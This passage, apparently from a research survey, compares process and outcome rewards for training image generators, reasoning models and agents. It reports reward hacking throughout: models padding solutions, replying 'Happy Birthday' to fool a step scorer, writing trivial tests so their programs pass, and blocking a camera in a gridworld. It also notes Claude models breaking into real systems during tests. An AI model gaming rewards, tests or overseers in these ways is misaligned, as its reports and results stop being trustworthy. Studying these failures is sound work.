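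Some researchers had hoped that step rewards would reduce hacking, also called overoptimisation, in which training pushes a reward so far that real quality suffers. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, a 2024 paper that *DenseGRPO* discusses, trained a temporal critic, a second network that learns to assign a reward to each denoising step. *DenseGRPO* instead used the reward model itself to score previews, because a critic requires more computing resources and adapts poorly to new tasks. Its results show that step rewards alone do not prevent hacking, but it did not test whether a learned critic would have done better.

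Changing the reward model may matter more than changing how training assigns its score to the steps. *Stepwise-Flow-GRPO* trained one generator on GenEval and another on UnifiedReward, both with step gains. The generator trained on GenEval scored higher on GenEval, at 0.87 against 0.74, although it also trained for much longer. The one trained on UnifiedReward made more realistic and better-looking pictures, in the researchers' judgement. *DenseGRPO* likewise suggests a larger and better reward model as a remedy for reward hacking, and does not propose going back to outcome rewards.

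The scores in these comparisons would not detect a loss of variety, because each rates one picture at a time. A generator might learn that a centred plate on a plain background scores well, and draw that for every request for "two red apples on a blue plate". Each picture could score highly, but a user who asked for ten would get ten near-copies. Neither *DenseGRPO* nor the paper on Stepwise-Flow-GRPO measures how much the finished pictures differ. Rewarding early steps could plausibly worsen the loss of variety, since those steps decide the layout, but testing that would require comparing many pictures made from the same prompt.

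PickScore and HPSv2 also predict human choices imperfectly, and a generator trained to raise these scores will learn to produce pictures that they overrate. A higher PickScore after training on PickScore is therefore weak evidence that people would like the pictures more. Yang and colleagues found that people preferred the version that gave early steps more weight, but that experiment changed only how a judgment of the final picture was divided among the steps. DenseGRPO and Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, which score intermediate states, report no comparison by human raters.

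## Training experiments on written reasoning

A model can reach a right answer through wrong steps, but people can check the steps when the reasoning is written out. Uesato and colleagues relied on such checks in 2022 for the first thorough comparison of step-based and answer-based training. They trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems answered wrongly. Reasoning error is the share of solutions with a right answer that contain at least one wrong step. Human annotators read solutions to 200 problems for each model to estimate reasoning error.

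### Right answers from wrong steps

The most process-based model in the comparison learned to imitate human-written solutions. The most outcome-based model started with five worked examples in its prompt and then trained by expert iteration. In each round, it wrote 96 solutions to each problem, the researchers kept those with the right answer, and the model learned to imitate them. Other versions kept the solutions that an outcome reward model (ORM) scored highest. Versions with a process reward model (PRM) wrote 96 candidates for each step and continued from the one the PRM scored highest.

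At test time, each model again wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

| Training | Choice at test time | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Right answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
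| Imitation, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two models reach correct answers almost equally often, and the second needed only a final answer for each training problem instead of a full solution. But its reasoning error is much higher. One of its solutions correctly concluded that a man uses 12 face masks every two days, after stating that there are two days in a day. The size of the gap is uncertain because annotators often disagreed. The reasoning errors are 4.8% and 7.9% if a step counts as wrong only when both annotators say so, and 18.0% and 31.7% if one annotator is enough.

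More surprisingly, the fourth row shows that training on ORM scores instead of right answers cut the reasoning error from 12.4% to 5.5%, although the ORM had learned only from final answers. When Uesato and colleagues compared the ORM's scores with human labels, the scores agreed with the step labels 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels only 77%. They suspect that the ORM ended up checking steps because recognising a bad step was easier than working out the answer.

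They expect this to happen less outside mathematics, because in mathematics bad steps rarely lead to good results. An assistant, for instance, might get better ratings from its users by manipulating them. The near tie between the ORM and the PRM is also weak evidence about human step labels, since the PRM was trained on only 1,560 annotated solutions and started from the ORM's weights.

### How models exploit step scores

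Uesato and colleagues used reward models to select solutions for imitation. Later experiments added the step scores directly to the reward, and the models learned to exploit them. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on maths problems. When they rewarded only correct answers, its accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 24.9% to 30.6%. When they added the scores of a PRM trained on sampled continuations, accuracy fell to 11.2% after the first pass through the training data and then fell further.

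The model had learned to pad its solutions, as expected when step scores are summed. It broke them into many short steps, and as the solutions grew longer, the steps shrank to a single word or an emoji. In one example, the PRM gave 0.98 to a step that read "Understand pattern" and between 0.12 and 0.20 to the meaningless steps at the end. Even these low scores added to the total, which reached 146.

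Gao and colleagues tried two repairs. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and sets anything positive to zero:

reward = min(score − η, 0)

A good step then gets no reward, and a bad one is penalized. The second method, Delta, gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. It drops the last step's score, since the reward for a right answer already covers it. The table applies both methods to a made-up solution with a mistake in step 3, using a threshold of 0.7. Each credit includes the rewards of all later steps but not the reward for a right answer.

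| Step | PRM score | Credit, plain sum | Credit, Clip | Credit, Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.6 | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.8 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Under the plain sum, the mistaken step receives more reward than the two sound steps after it, only because it comes earlier. Under Clip, the mistake lowers the reward for every step that led to it. Under Delta, the later scores cancel, so each step before the last receives only its own score, and adding steps no longer raises the total.

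Delta resembles the telescoping rewards from reward shaping, but it subtracts in the opposite direction, so a step's own score stays in its credit. Delta therefore still pushes the model towards steps that the PRM scores highly, and the theorem that shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged does not apply.

| Reward | Accuracy, most likely answer | Accuracy, sampled answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% | 16.8% |
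| Right answers only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| + ORM | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| + PRM, plain sum | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| + PRM with Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| + PRM with Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| + PRM with both | 31.4% | 28.2% |

The repairs removed the damage, but the step scores then added only about one percentage point. The ORM added nothing, probably because the model was already learning from the true answers that the ORM tries to predict. Gao and colleagues also tested a standard normalisation of the PRM scores. The result was 29.7% after two passes through the data but fell to 12.4% by the fifth, so a shorter experiment would not have shown the failure.

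### Scoring a solution by its worst step

When researchers use a PRM to choose among finished solutions, they often rate each solution by its lowest step score, because one bad step can ruin a proof however good the others are. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) applied this rule to training with a method called PURE. Every step up to and including the worst one is credited with the worst step's score, and later steps get zero. Adding a harmless step therefore earns no extra reward, because it does not change the lowest score.

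In practice they use a smooth version of the rule. If step i has score rᵢ, its new score is

rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

and the training algorithm adds up the new scores as usual. The fraction is a weight that grows as the score falls. When T is small, nearly all the weight goes to the worst step.

The next table shows one of the real training examples, a problem about rotating a complex number. The model wrote three steps of thinking about the problem and six solution steps, four of which were wrong. The PRM gave negative scores to the wrong steps.

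| Step | Part | PRM score | Credit, plain sum | Credit, PURE with T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | thinking | 0.97 | +2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 | thinking | 0.75 | +1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 | thinking | 0.99 | +0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | solution | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | solution | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | solution | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | solution | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | solution | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
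| 9 | solution | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

The plain sum makes all the thinking steps more likely and all the solving steps less likely, including step 4, which was correct. A model trained this way learns to talk about problems without solving them. PURE makes all nine steps less likely and penalizes step 5, the first mistake, most heavily. The actual runs used a T of 0.1, which would put about 82% of the weight on step 7 in this example, compared with 24% when T is 1.

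Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on PRM800K, OpenAI's set of human step labels, and used it to train three base models. With the plain sum, training collapsed at step 25. With PURE, it stayed stable long enough to match training on right answers, and it reached the same accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% of the training steps. The best results came from adding an answer check for only a tenth of the 8,000 training problems. These are average scores on five maths benchmarks:

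| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.5 | 38.6 | 39.5 |
| Right answers | 40.6 | 43.8 | 48.3 |
| PRM with PURE | 40.3 | 45.6 | 49.3 |
| PRM with PURE, plus some answers | 43.3 | 47.6 | 53.3 |

The combined reward's five-point lead over the reward for right answers in the last column comes almost entirely from AMC23, which has only 40 problems. The combined reward scored 82.5 there, and the reward for right answers scored 60.0. The average lead on the other four benchmarks is 0.6 points. The other two models improved more evenly across benchmarks. All these scores come from each run's best saved version, so they don't show what happened when training continued.

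More hacking followed. When the PRM was the only reward, its scores kept rising after step 270 while the share of right answers fell sharply. The model had begun to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM processes text from left to right, so its score for a polite opening can't reflect the fact that no solution follows. In another variant, where the researchers compared each solution with the average step score of the others, the model learned to write one enormous step. Cheng and colleagues conclude that hacking is inevitable when a PRM of this type is the only reward, and that better formulas only delay it.

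The answer check also missed some bad solutions. In a run that combined double-weighted PRM scores with some answer checks, training collapsed at step 365. The model had started to produce long, repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer. The checker passed them, the PRM did not detect the repetition, and within five updates all of the model's solutions were repetitive.

### Keeping the final answer in charge

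Several methods from 2026 combine the two kinds of reward so that step scores cannot outweigh the answer. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the problem as adding step feedback without losing the reliability of an answer check. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Save the Good Prefix* that an answer reward gives no credit to the sound opening of a solution that fails later, which is a reason to want step feedback.

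PROGRS is a method for limiting the reward that fluent wrong answers get from step scores. Suppose two wrong solutions have average step scores of 0.9 and 0.5. If the trainer adds these scores as bonuses, both solutions earn more reward, and the first may earn nearly as much as a right answer. PROGRS subtracts the wrong group's average, 0.7, which leaves bonuses of +0.2 and −0.2. The first solution still earns more than the second, but the bonuses for wrong answers now average zero. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which introduces the method, argues that even an accurate PRM needs such a rule, because positive bonuses on wrong solutions can distort training whatever their source. The paper also describes an alternative, PROF, which removes training examples where the step scores and the final answer disagree.

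### Rewarding progress

The PRMs in these experiments judge how good a step or partial solution is. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step reward should instead measure how much the step changes the chance of a right answer, even if the step is clumsy or restates something. They also argue that the chance should belong to a different model from the one in training. They call this other model the prover. A step's credit is

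chance that the trained model succeeds after the step + α × (prover's chance after the step − prover's chance before it)

where α sets the weight of the prover's opinion.

If the trained model were its own prover, the second term would add nothing, because ordinary reinforcement learning already credits steps with the model's own advantages. Very weak provers fail and very strong ones succeed whatever steps came before, so their success rates don't distinguish good steps from bad. A convenient prover of intermediate strength is the trained model given K attempts at each problem, with only the best one counted. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Suppose a step raises p from 0.1 to 0.3.

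| Attempts (K) | Chance before | Chance after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The step's contribution is twice as visible with four attempts (K = 4) but is hidden with 32. In the researchers' tests of search at test time, K = 4 worked best for most models.

The formula credits each step only with its own progress under the prover. If it also counted later progress, the prover's terms would telescope to the final result minus the prover's chance of success at the start, and the choice of prover would affect only the noise. The method therefore ignores later progress on purpose. The risk is that a prover that disagrees with the trained model about which steps are good will push the model in the wrong direction. By the team's theorem, each update improves the model more when the prover distinguishes more strongly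 between the model's steps, and less when the prover and the model disagree more.

Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Both ended up more than 7% more accurate than with outcome rewards alone, and reached the same accuracy with about a sixth as much training. Earlier automatic PRMs had improved on outcome rewards by only 1% or 2%. The original 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both. The trained models overtook it within a few updates, so the benefit did not come from imitating a stronger model.

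The researchers attribute much of the gain to exploration. An outcome reward makes every step of a failed solution less likely, while the progress reward still favours the steps that helped. Once each model was allowed 64 attempts at a problem, the one trained on outcome rewards did worse than the model before reinforcement learning, apparently because it had become too uniform. The model trained on progress stayed ahead of both. When the team instead rewarded the strong prover's chance of success, rather than the change in it, the trained model learned to rephrase the question and stop, since rephrasing doesn't lower a strong prover's chance of success.

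*Discovering Process–Outcome Credit in Multi-Step LLM Reasoning* (2026) proposes rewarding a step only for the information it adds beyond the highest level that the solution has reached so far. If that level goes from 0.2 to 0.5, down to 0.3, back to 0.5 and up to 0.7, the four steps earn 0.3, 0, 0 and 0.2. A model can't gain extra reward by going back and forth, as it could if the trainer rewarded every rise and ignored the falls. But a solution that reaches 0.9 and then goes wrong keeps everything it earned on the way up, so the final answer still has to count separately.

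### Step rewards learned from final answers

PRIME, a method from Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, gets a reward for every token without any step labels or sampled continuations. It relies on a way of building a reward model that *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) introduced. The reward model is itself a language model, and its score for a whole answer is

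β × log(its probability of the answer / a reference model's probability of the answer)

Training makes this score high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm is a sum with one term per token, and each term serves as that token's reward. The progress advantage for agents uses the same kind of ratio but computes it from existing models, while PRIME trains a reward model for the purpose.

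PRIME also keeps training the reward model along with the reasoner, updating it on each new batch of solutions according to which answers were right, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains. This should make padding harder to exploit than with a fixed PRM. The token rewards add up to a single judgement of the whole answer, so padding raises the total only if it makes the reward model more confident in that answer. If that confidence is misplaced, training on the next batch of labels will tend to lower it.

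Cui and colleagues report that PRIME improved a model based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B by an average of 15.1% across several benchmarks. The team's model card, *Eurus 2 7B PRIME*, lists an average of 48.9, a gain of 16.7 points. Both gains are relative to the model before reinforcement learning, so they combine the effect of step rewards with that of reinforcement learning in general. Results from Cheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning in general had the larger effect. On the same five benchmarks and from the same base model, they list 48.9 for PRIME and 48.0 and 48.3 for two models rewarded only for right answers. The comparison is rough because PRIME used about 150,000 problems and the other two about 8,000, but a large benefit from the token rewards in final accuracy seems unlikely.

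Token rewards of this kind may help training even if they don't identify mistakes. Fan and colleagues found that implicit rewards often fail to locate the step where a solution goes wrong. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, additional training on Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve the reward model.

### Matching steps to a reference solution

Process rewards had a large advantage in one experiment on a very small model. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K, whose solutions include the intermediate calculations. Their process reward is the fraction of steps in the model's solution that match those calculations, with a penalty if the solution is more than 1.5 times as long as the reference solution. They also mixed this reward with one for the final answer.

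| Weight on steps | Weight on answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% |

The process reward led by ten points, and it involved no learned judge that the model could exploit. However, it provided much more information about each problem than the answer alone. It also combined its judgments of the steps into a single number for each solution, so the training algorithm received no information about which step deserved the credit. Much of the benefit may come from partial credit, because a weak model that rarely finishes a problem correctly can still learn from getting two calculations out of four right.

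The results for reasoning quality were the opposite. The paper's abstract states that process rewards produced more valid steps and solutions closer to the reference length, but its table of results, based on 45 problems, contradicts this.

| Training | Solutions with valid reasoning | Average deviation from reference length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 3.0 steps |
| Steps only | 22% | 6.5 steps |
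| Answers only | 40% | 3.6 steps |
| 0.9 steps, 0.1 answers | 60% | 3.5 steps |

By this measure, the model trained only on steps had the highest accuracy and the worst reasoning. Its solutions were long and often contradicted themselves, although each line might match a correct calculation. Putting a little weight on the answer seems to have fixed most of these problems while lowering accuracy by less than three points. But GPT-4o annotated the errors, and each figure comes from one training run, so a second run could well change the ranking of the mixtures, including the odd result that a small weight on steps did worse than none.

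### Tentative claims in factual reasoning

Outside mathematics, a judge can check reasoning claim by claim. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two models to make fewer false statements. A larger language model split each long answer into claims and checked them against reference texts. The answer earned a reward of 1 only if the texts supported every claim, minus small penalties for bad formatting and too little content.

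The experiments compared three approaches: checking every claim in the reasoning, checking only the answer, and asking the model to summarise its reasoning and checking the summary. Checking all the reasoning improved results on Facts Grounding, which tests whether answers stick to a document, but worsened them on LongFact, which asks open questions about the world. It also took much more computation.

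Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge may have mistaken tentative steps for final claims. A model that writes "perhaps it was 1912; no, the treaty came later" has made a false statement and corrected it, and good reasoning often includes such corrections. A reward that requires every claim to be true penalizes the correction along with the error. The all-or-nothing rule makes this worse for long reasoning. If each claim has a 2% chance of failing the check, an answer with five claims passes 90% of the time, but reasoning with 50 claims passes only 36%.

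The researchers used the summary version in their main experiments because they considered it the more balanced option. Its advantage over ignoring the reasoning is less clear. The table shows the percentage of long answers in which every claim was correct.

| Model and test | Before training | Answer only | Answer and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, Facts Grounding | 35.0 | 82.3 | 79.4 |
| MiMo-7B, FactScore | 1.0 | 21.2 | 10.0 |
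| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 32.0 | 43.0 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, Facts Grounding | 47.1 | 82.4 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, FactScore | 5.0 | 44.0 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 38.0 | 74.7 | 73.0 |

Ignoring the reasoning did better in four of the six rows. This measure also counts a refusal as correct, and the trained Qwen model refused about 30% of FactScore's questions. On TriviaQA, a test with short answers, the summary version of Qwen gave more right answers (45.4% against 41.2%) but also more wrong ones (28.9% against 18.8%). Whether this less cautious model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

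### Diffusion language models

Most language models write from left to right, so an unfinished solution is a readable beginning. A diffusion language model starts from a row of blanks and fills in many positions at once, in any order. Halfway through, the text may contain part of the last line and nothing of the second. A PRM built to score complete steps in order was not trained on text like this.

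Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards*, tried a pretrained process reward model (PRM). It often returned invalid numbers, more than doubled the time per training step, and encouraged reward hacking. On MATH, the scores the PRM gave rose steadily during training while accuracy fell.

Their own method avoids judging the partial text. It has the model finish the text from two points in the process and compares how often the answers are right:

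process reward = share right when finishing from a partly filled text − share right when starting from blanks

If the model solves a problem in two of six attempts that start from blanks, and in five of six that start from a half-filled text, the reward is 5/6 − 2/6 = 0.5. This is a predicted-outcome score, and it adds little computation because the training algorithm already generates the attempts from blanks. Each training step took 3.42 seconds instead of 3.19.

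The method adds the process reward only to solutions that did better than their group's average on the final answer. When the researchers added it to all solutions, accuracy on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, was 6 to 11 points lower, depending on how much text the model could generate. This supports the concern behind PROGRS that rewarding the steps of wrong solutions does harm.

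| Task | Length 128, outcome only | Length 128, with process reward | Length 512, outcome only | Length 512, with process reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 33.2 | 51.6 | 37.1 | 56.3 |
| Sudoku | 18.4 | 22.4 | 11.0 | 16.1 |
| GSM8K | 72.6 | 72.9 | 81.9 | 82.4 |
| MATH | 33.2 | 32.0 | 39.2 | 38.4 |

The process reward produced large gains on Countdown, moderate gains on Sudoku and almost none on ordinary maths problems. On Countdown, the model trained on outcomes alone had filled much of its text with empty phrases and settled the answer in the last few steps. With the process reward, stopping halfway and filling in all the remaining blanks at once gave the right answer 27% of the time, up from 7%. The reward seems mainly to teach the model to use its early steps, which helps most on tasks where it had been wasting them.

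### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Some models do their intermediate reasoning in vectors, lists of numbers inside the network, and produce text only for the answer. Nobody can read these intermediate steps or mark them as wrong. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, studied how to train this kind of reasoning with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on an enlarged version of GSM8K. Their experiments use no reward and instead test which correct text the model should learn to reproduce.

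When the text was only the final answer, six steps of hidden reasoning did no better than no reasoning. The researchers traced the training signal back from the answer and found it concentrated on the first hidden step and very weak at the other five. The model had learned a shortcut that barely used the later steps. The hidden vectors also drifted away from the region that the network uses to represent written reasoning.

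Training worked much better when it replaced written reasoning gradually. In the first stage, the model replaces the first written step with vectors, then writes the remaining steps and the answer. In the next stage, it replaces the first two steps, and so on. Each hidden step must therefore carry enough information to predict the next written step, which gives it a closer target than the final answer.

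Chen and colleagues also compared two ways of tying each vector to the written step it represents. One pulls the vector towards a fixed numerical encoding of the step, which tended to make the vectors for different steps more alike and lose information. The other uses a separate decoder to reconstruct the step from the vector, which lets the model arrange the information more freely. Reconstruction preserved more information. Across the models they tested, accuracy was higher when a probe could recover more of the written reasoning from the vectors.

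In these experiments, hidden reasoning worked best when it stayed close to something a person could read. The training method may partly explain this, since every successful version learned from written solutions and had no chance to develop a way of reasoning that nobody had written down.

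## Training experiments on agents that act

An agent's steps change things outside the model, which makes them harder to reward than written reasoning. Runs are also long. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) note that a task in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, can take 50 steps and over 20,000 tokens. Success can also be rare early in training. If an agent succeeds in 2% of its runs, a group of eight runs will contain no successes 85% of the time, and GRPO will learn nothing from that group because every run's reward equals the group average.

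An agent's task usually has no single correct path. A shopping agent can search by brand or by price and reach the same product, so a trainer can't simply match its steps to a reference solution the way Palandye and colleagues did with maths calculations. Judges are also worse at finding errors in agent runs than in maths.

Finally, an action can do harm even when the final result is good. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A score based only on completing the exercise would not have counted the harm.

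Most research on step rewards for agents aims to speed up learning or raise success rates. MONA, described below, aims instead to prevent harm.

### A search agent trained on 5,000 questions

ReasonRAG is an agent that writes search queries, picks out evidence from the documents it finds, and answers questions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (*Process vs. Outcome Reward*, 2025) trained it with scores for its individual steps and compared it with Search-R1, a search agent that learned only from whether its final answers were right. They argue that outcome rewards are inefficient, partly because the agent has to finish a whole run before it gets any feedback.

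They scored each step by sampling continuations from it and averaging this quantity:

match with the right answer × α^(number of steps in the run)

The match is between 0 and 1, and α, which is at most 1, penalises long runs. Suppose α is 0.9. After one search query, three of four continuations find the right answer in three steps, so the query scores 0.75 × 0.9³ = 0.55. After another, all four find it but take six steps, so that query scores 0.9⁶ = 0.53. The first query scores higher even though it leads to the right answer less often. The choice of α therefore determines how much accuracy the trainer gives up for speed.

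Zhang and colleagues used DPO to train ReasonRAG on about 13,000 pairs of better and worse steps. They generated the pairs from 4,603 questions with a tree search that explored promising branches more. They report that ReasonRAG outperformed Search-R1 on five question-answering benchmarks, although Search-R1 had trained on 90,000 questions.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step scores. GPT-4o generated the training steps for ReasonRAG, which is based on the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. ReasonRAG could therefore learn from a stronger model's queries, whereas Search-R1 learned from its own attempts. A fairer test would train a second agent on the same GPT-4o runs, using preferences between whole runs. The saving is also smaller than it appears from the number of questions, because the tree search simulated many runs for each question.

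### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO), the method of Feng and colleagues, needs no sampled continuations, because it uses states that happen to recur. When an agent attempts the same task several times, its runs often pass through the same room or web page. GiGPO groups these visits and compares what followed each action. *State2State* (2026), which uses the method, gives the formula as

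credit for an action = advantage of the whole run + ω × advantage among actions from the same state

where ω sets the weight of the second term. The first term is the ordinary GRPO advantage. The second compares the discounted rewards that followed the action with the average for that state.

Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a page of search results in WebShop, a simulated shopping site. In one run, the agent opens the wrong item, goes back, opens the right item and buys it. In another, it clicks "next page" and never finds the product. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a reward of 1 for the purchase, the comparison looks like this:

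| Action on the results page | Discounted later reward | Same-state advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Open the right item | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Open the wrong item | 0.86 | +0.25 |
| Next page | 0 | −0.60 |

GRPO would give both clicks in the successful run the same credit. GiGPO ranks the right click above the wrong one, but only because the wrong click came earlier, so its reward is discounted more. Without discounting, the two would get equal credit. The wrong click still gets positive credit because the agent recovered from it.

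Feng and colleagues report that GiGPO outperforms GRPO by more than 12% on ALFWorld and more than 9% on WebShop, with almost no added training time. In *RSPO*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) reran both methods with two sizes of Qwen model and three runs each. On ALFWorld, GiGPO's success rate was 20 points higher than GRPO's with the smaller model and 14 points higher with the larger one. On WebShop, the differences were only 2 and 7 points, and repeated runs of the same method varied by several points.

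The method depends on states recurring. If only one run reaches a state, there is nothing to compare the action with, so its same-state advantage is zero and the step gets ordinary GRPO credit. Rooms and shop pages recur often, but an agent that edits a large program will probably rarely reach exactly the same set of files in two runs. Two states can also look the same but differ in something hidden, like the stale cache in Zhang's server example, and the method then compares actions taken in different situations.

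### When step scores disagree with results

A trained judge can score any step, whether or not the state recurs, but its scores may conflict with the final result. Liu and colleagues trained such a judge on complete runs, so that its step scores would add up to each run's final reward. They then trained an agent on WebShop with the sum of these scores as its only reward. Although the judge had learned only from final results, the agent's success rate rose at first and then fell, while its average score from the judge kept rising.

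Their remedy, Reward-Swap Policy Optimization (RSPO), uses the step scores only to find useful runs:

1. The trainer copies the agent and trains the copy on the step scores for three updates.
2. The copy attempts a batch of tasks, and the trainer replaces the step scores of these runs with their actual results.
3. The trainer updates the original agent three times using actual results. Seven-eighths of the data comes from its own new runs and one-eighth from the copy's most successful runs.
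4. The cycle starts again with a fresh copy of the updated agent.

The final agent never trains directly on step scores, so the judge's errors may waste some attempts but do not become part of the agent's goal. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Test and model size | GRPO | GRPO with RSPO | GiGPO | GiGPO with RSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | 69.0 | 74.7 | 88.8 | 90.4 |
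| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 78.4 | 80.2 | 92.4 | 95.3 |
| WebShop, 1.5 billion | 65.1 | 70.6 | 67.4 | 75.3 |
| WebShop, 7 billion | 68.5 | 75.0 | 75.3 | 77.3 |

RSPO helped in every row, but on ALFWorld, adding it to GRPO helped much less than switching to GiGPO. It also needs more than twice as many attempts for each update of the final agent, because the copy has to train and collect runs too. The extra attempts don't seem to explain the gain, because the smaller model's success rate on WebShop was 70.6% with normal RSPO but only 64.1% when the researchers trained the copy on actual results instead of step scores.

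The benefit disappeared if the copy trained on the step scores for too long. In a separate set of WebShop runs, three updates at a time gave a success rate of 66.4%, while five or ten gave 61.7%, the same as plain GRPO. Adding a lot of random noise to the step scores lowered the rate to 60.9%.

RSPO settles every disagreement in favour of the final result, which is safe only if that result measures what people want. If the copy learned to pass a test by deleting a database, RSPO would label the run a success and train the original agent on it.

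### How MONA rewards an action

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses cases where the result itself can't be trusted. Its method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. The early steps may look harmless, and the overseer may never work out their purpose.

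Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action with the highest

immediate reward + expected rewards from all later steps

MONA replaces the second term:

immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a language model or a research team, but can't base the approval on what happens after the action. The trainer cuts each run into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each step's reward, and runs an ordinary training algorithm. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that the overseer expects to be useful.

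MONA differs from just giving step rewards. In the process version of GRPO, for example, a step's credit includes the scores of later steps, so an agent can still gain by setting up a later hack. MONA removes this incentive by using short-sighted credit, which can cause problems in other settings. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its immediate state, its immediate reward and the approval, but not later states or rewards.

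The agent may therefore still try to impress the overseer, and it may by chance take the first step of a multi-step hack if that step looks good to the overseer. A model that acquired its own goals elsewhere in training could also pursue a long scheme without being rewarded for it.

### Writing tests and then code

In their test-driven-development experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had an agent, Gemini 1.5 Flash, write ten tests for a programming problem and then write a program. Another language model rated the tests for correctness but was not instructed to check whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score was the share of the agent's tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The agent could therefore make the programming step easy by writing trivial tests.

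The test rating counted for a tenth as much as the program's score. Suppose that thorough tests get a rating of 0.9 and the program then passes 70% of them, while trivial tests get 0.8 and the program passes them all. Ignoring the length penalty, the first step receives this credit:

| Tests | Weighted rating | Program's score | Credit in ordinary training | Credit in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
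| Thorough | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Trivial | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.08 |

Both methods use the same two scores, but ordinary training favours trivial tests and MONA favours thorough ones.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent, given a sorting problem, wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents earned more measured reward, but the MONA agents did better on high-quality tests the researchers had withheld.

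The setting was somewhat artificial. Gemini could already solve most such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. The result also depends on the rater. In episode *43* of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, who worked on MONA, why trivial tests would score lower if they were correct. Lindner thought the rater also gave slightly higher scores to more comprehensive tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. If it had scored both kinds equally, MONA would not have pushed the agent towards trivial tests or away from them. The team did not try rewarding correctness alone.

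### Blocking the camera

The gridworld experiment, Camera Dropbox, tested longer plans. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. It earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent is supposed to score once. But if the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both into the hole.

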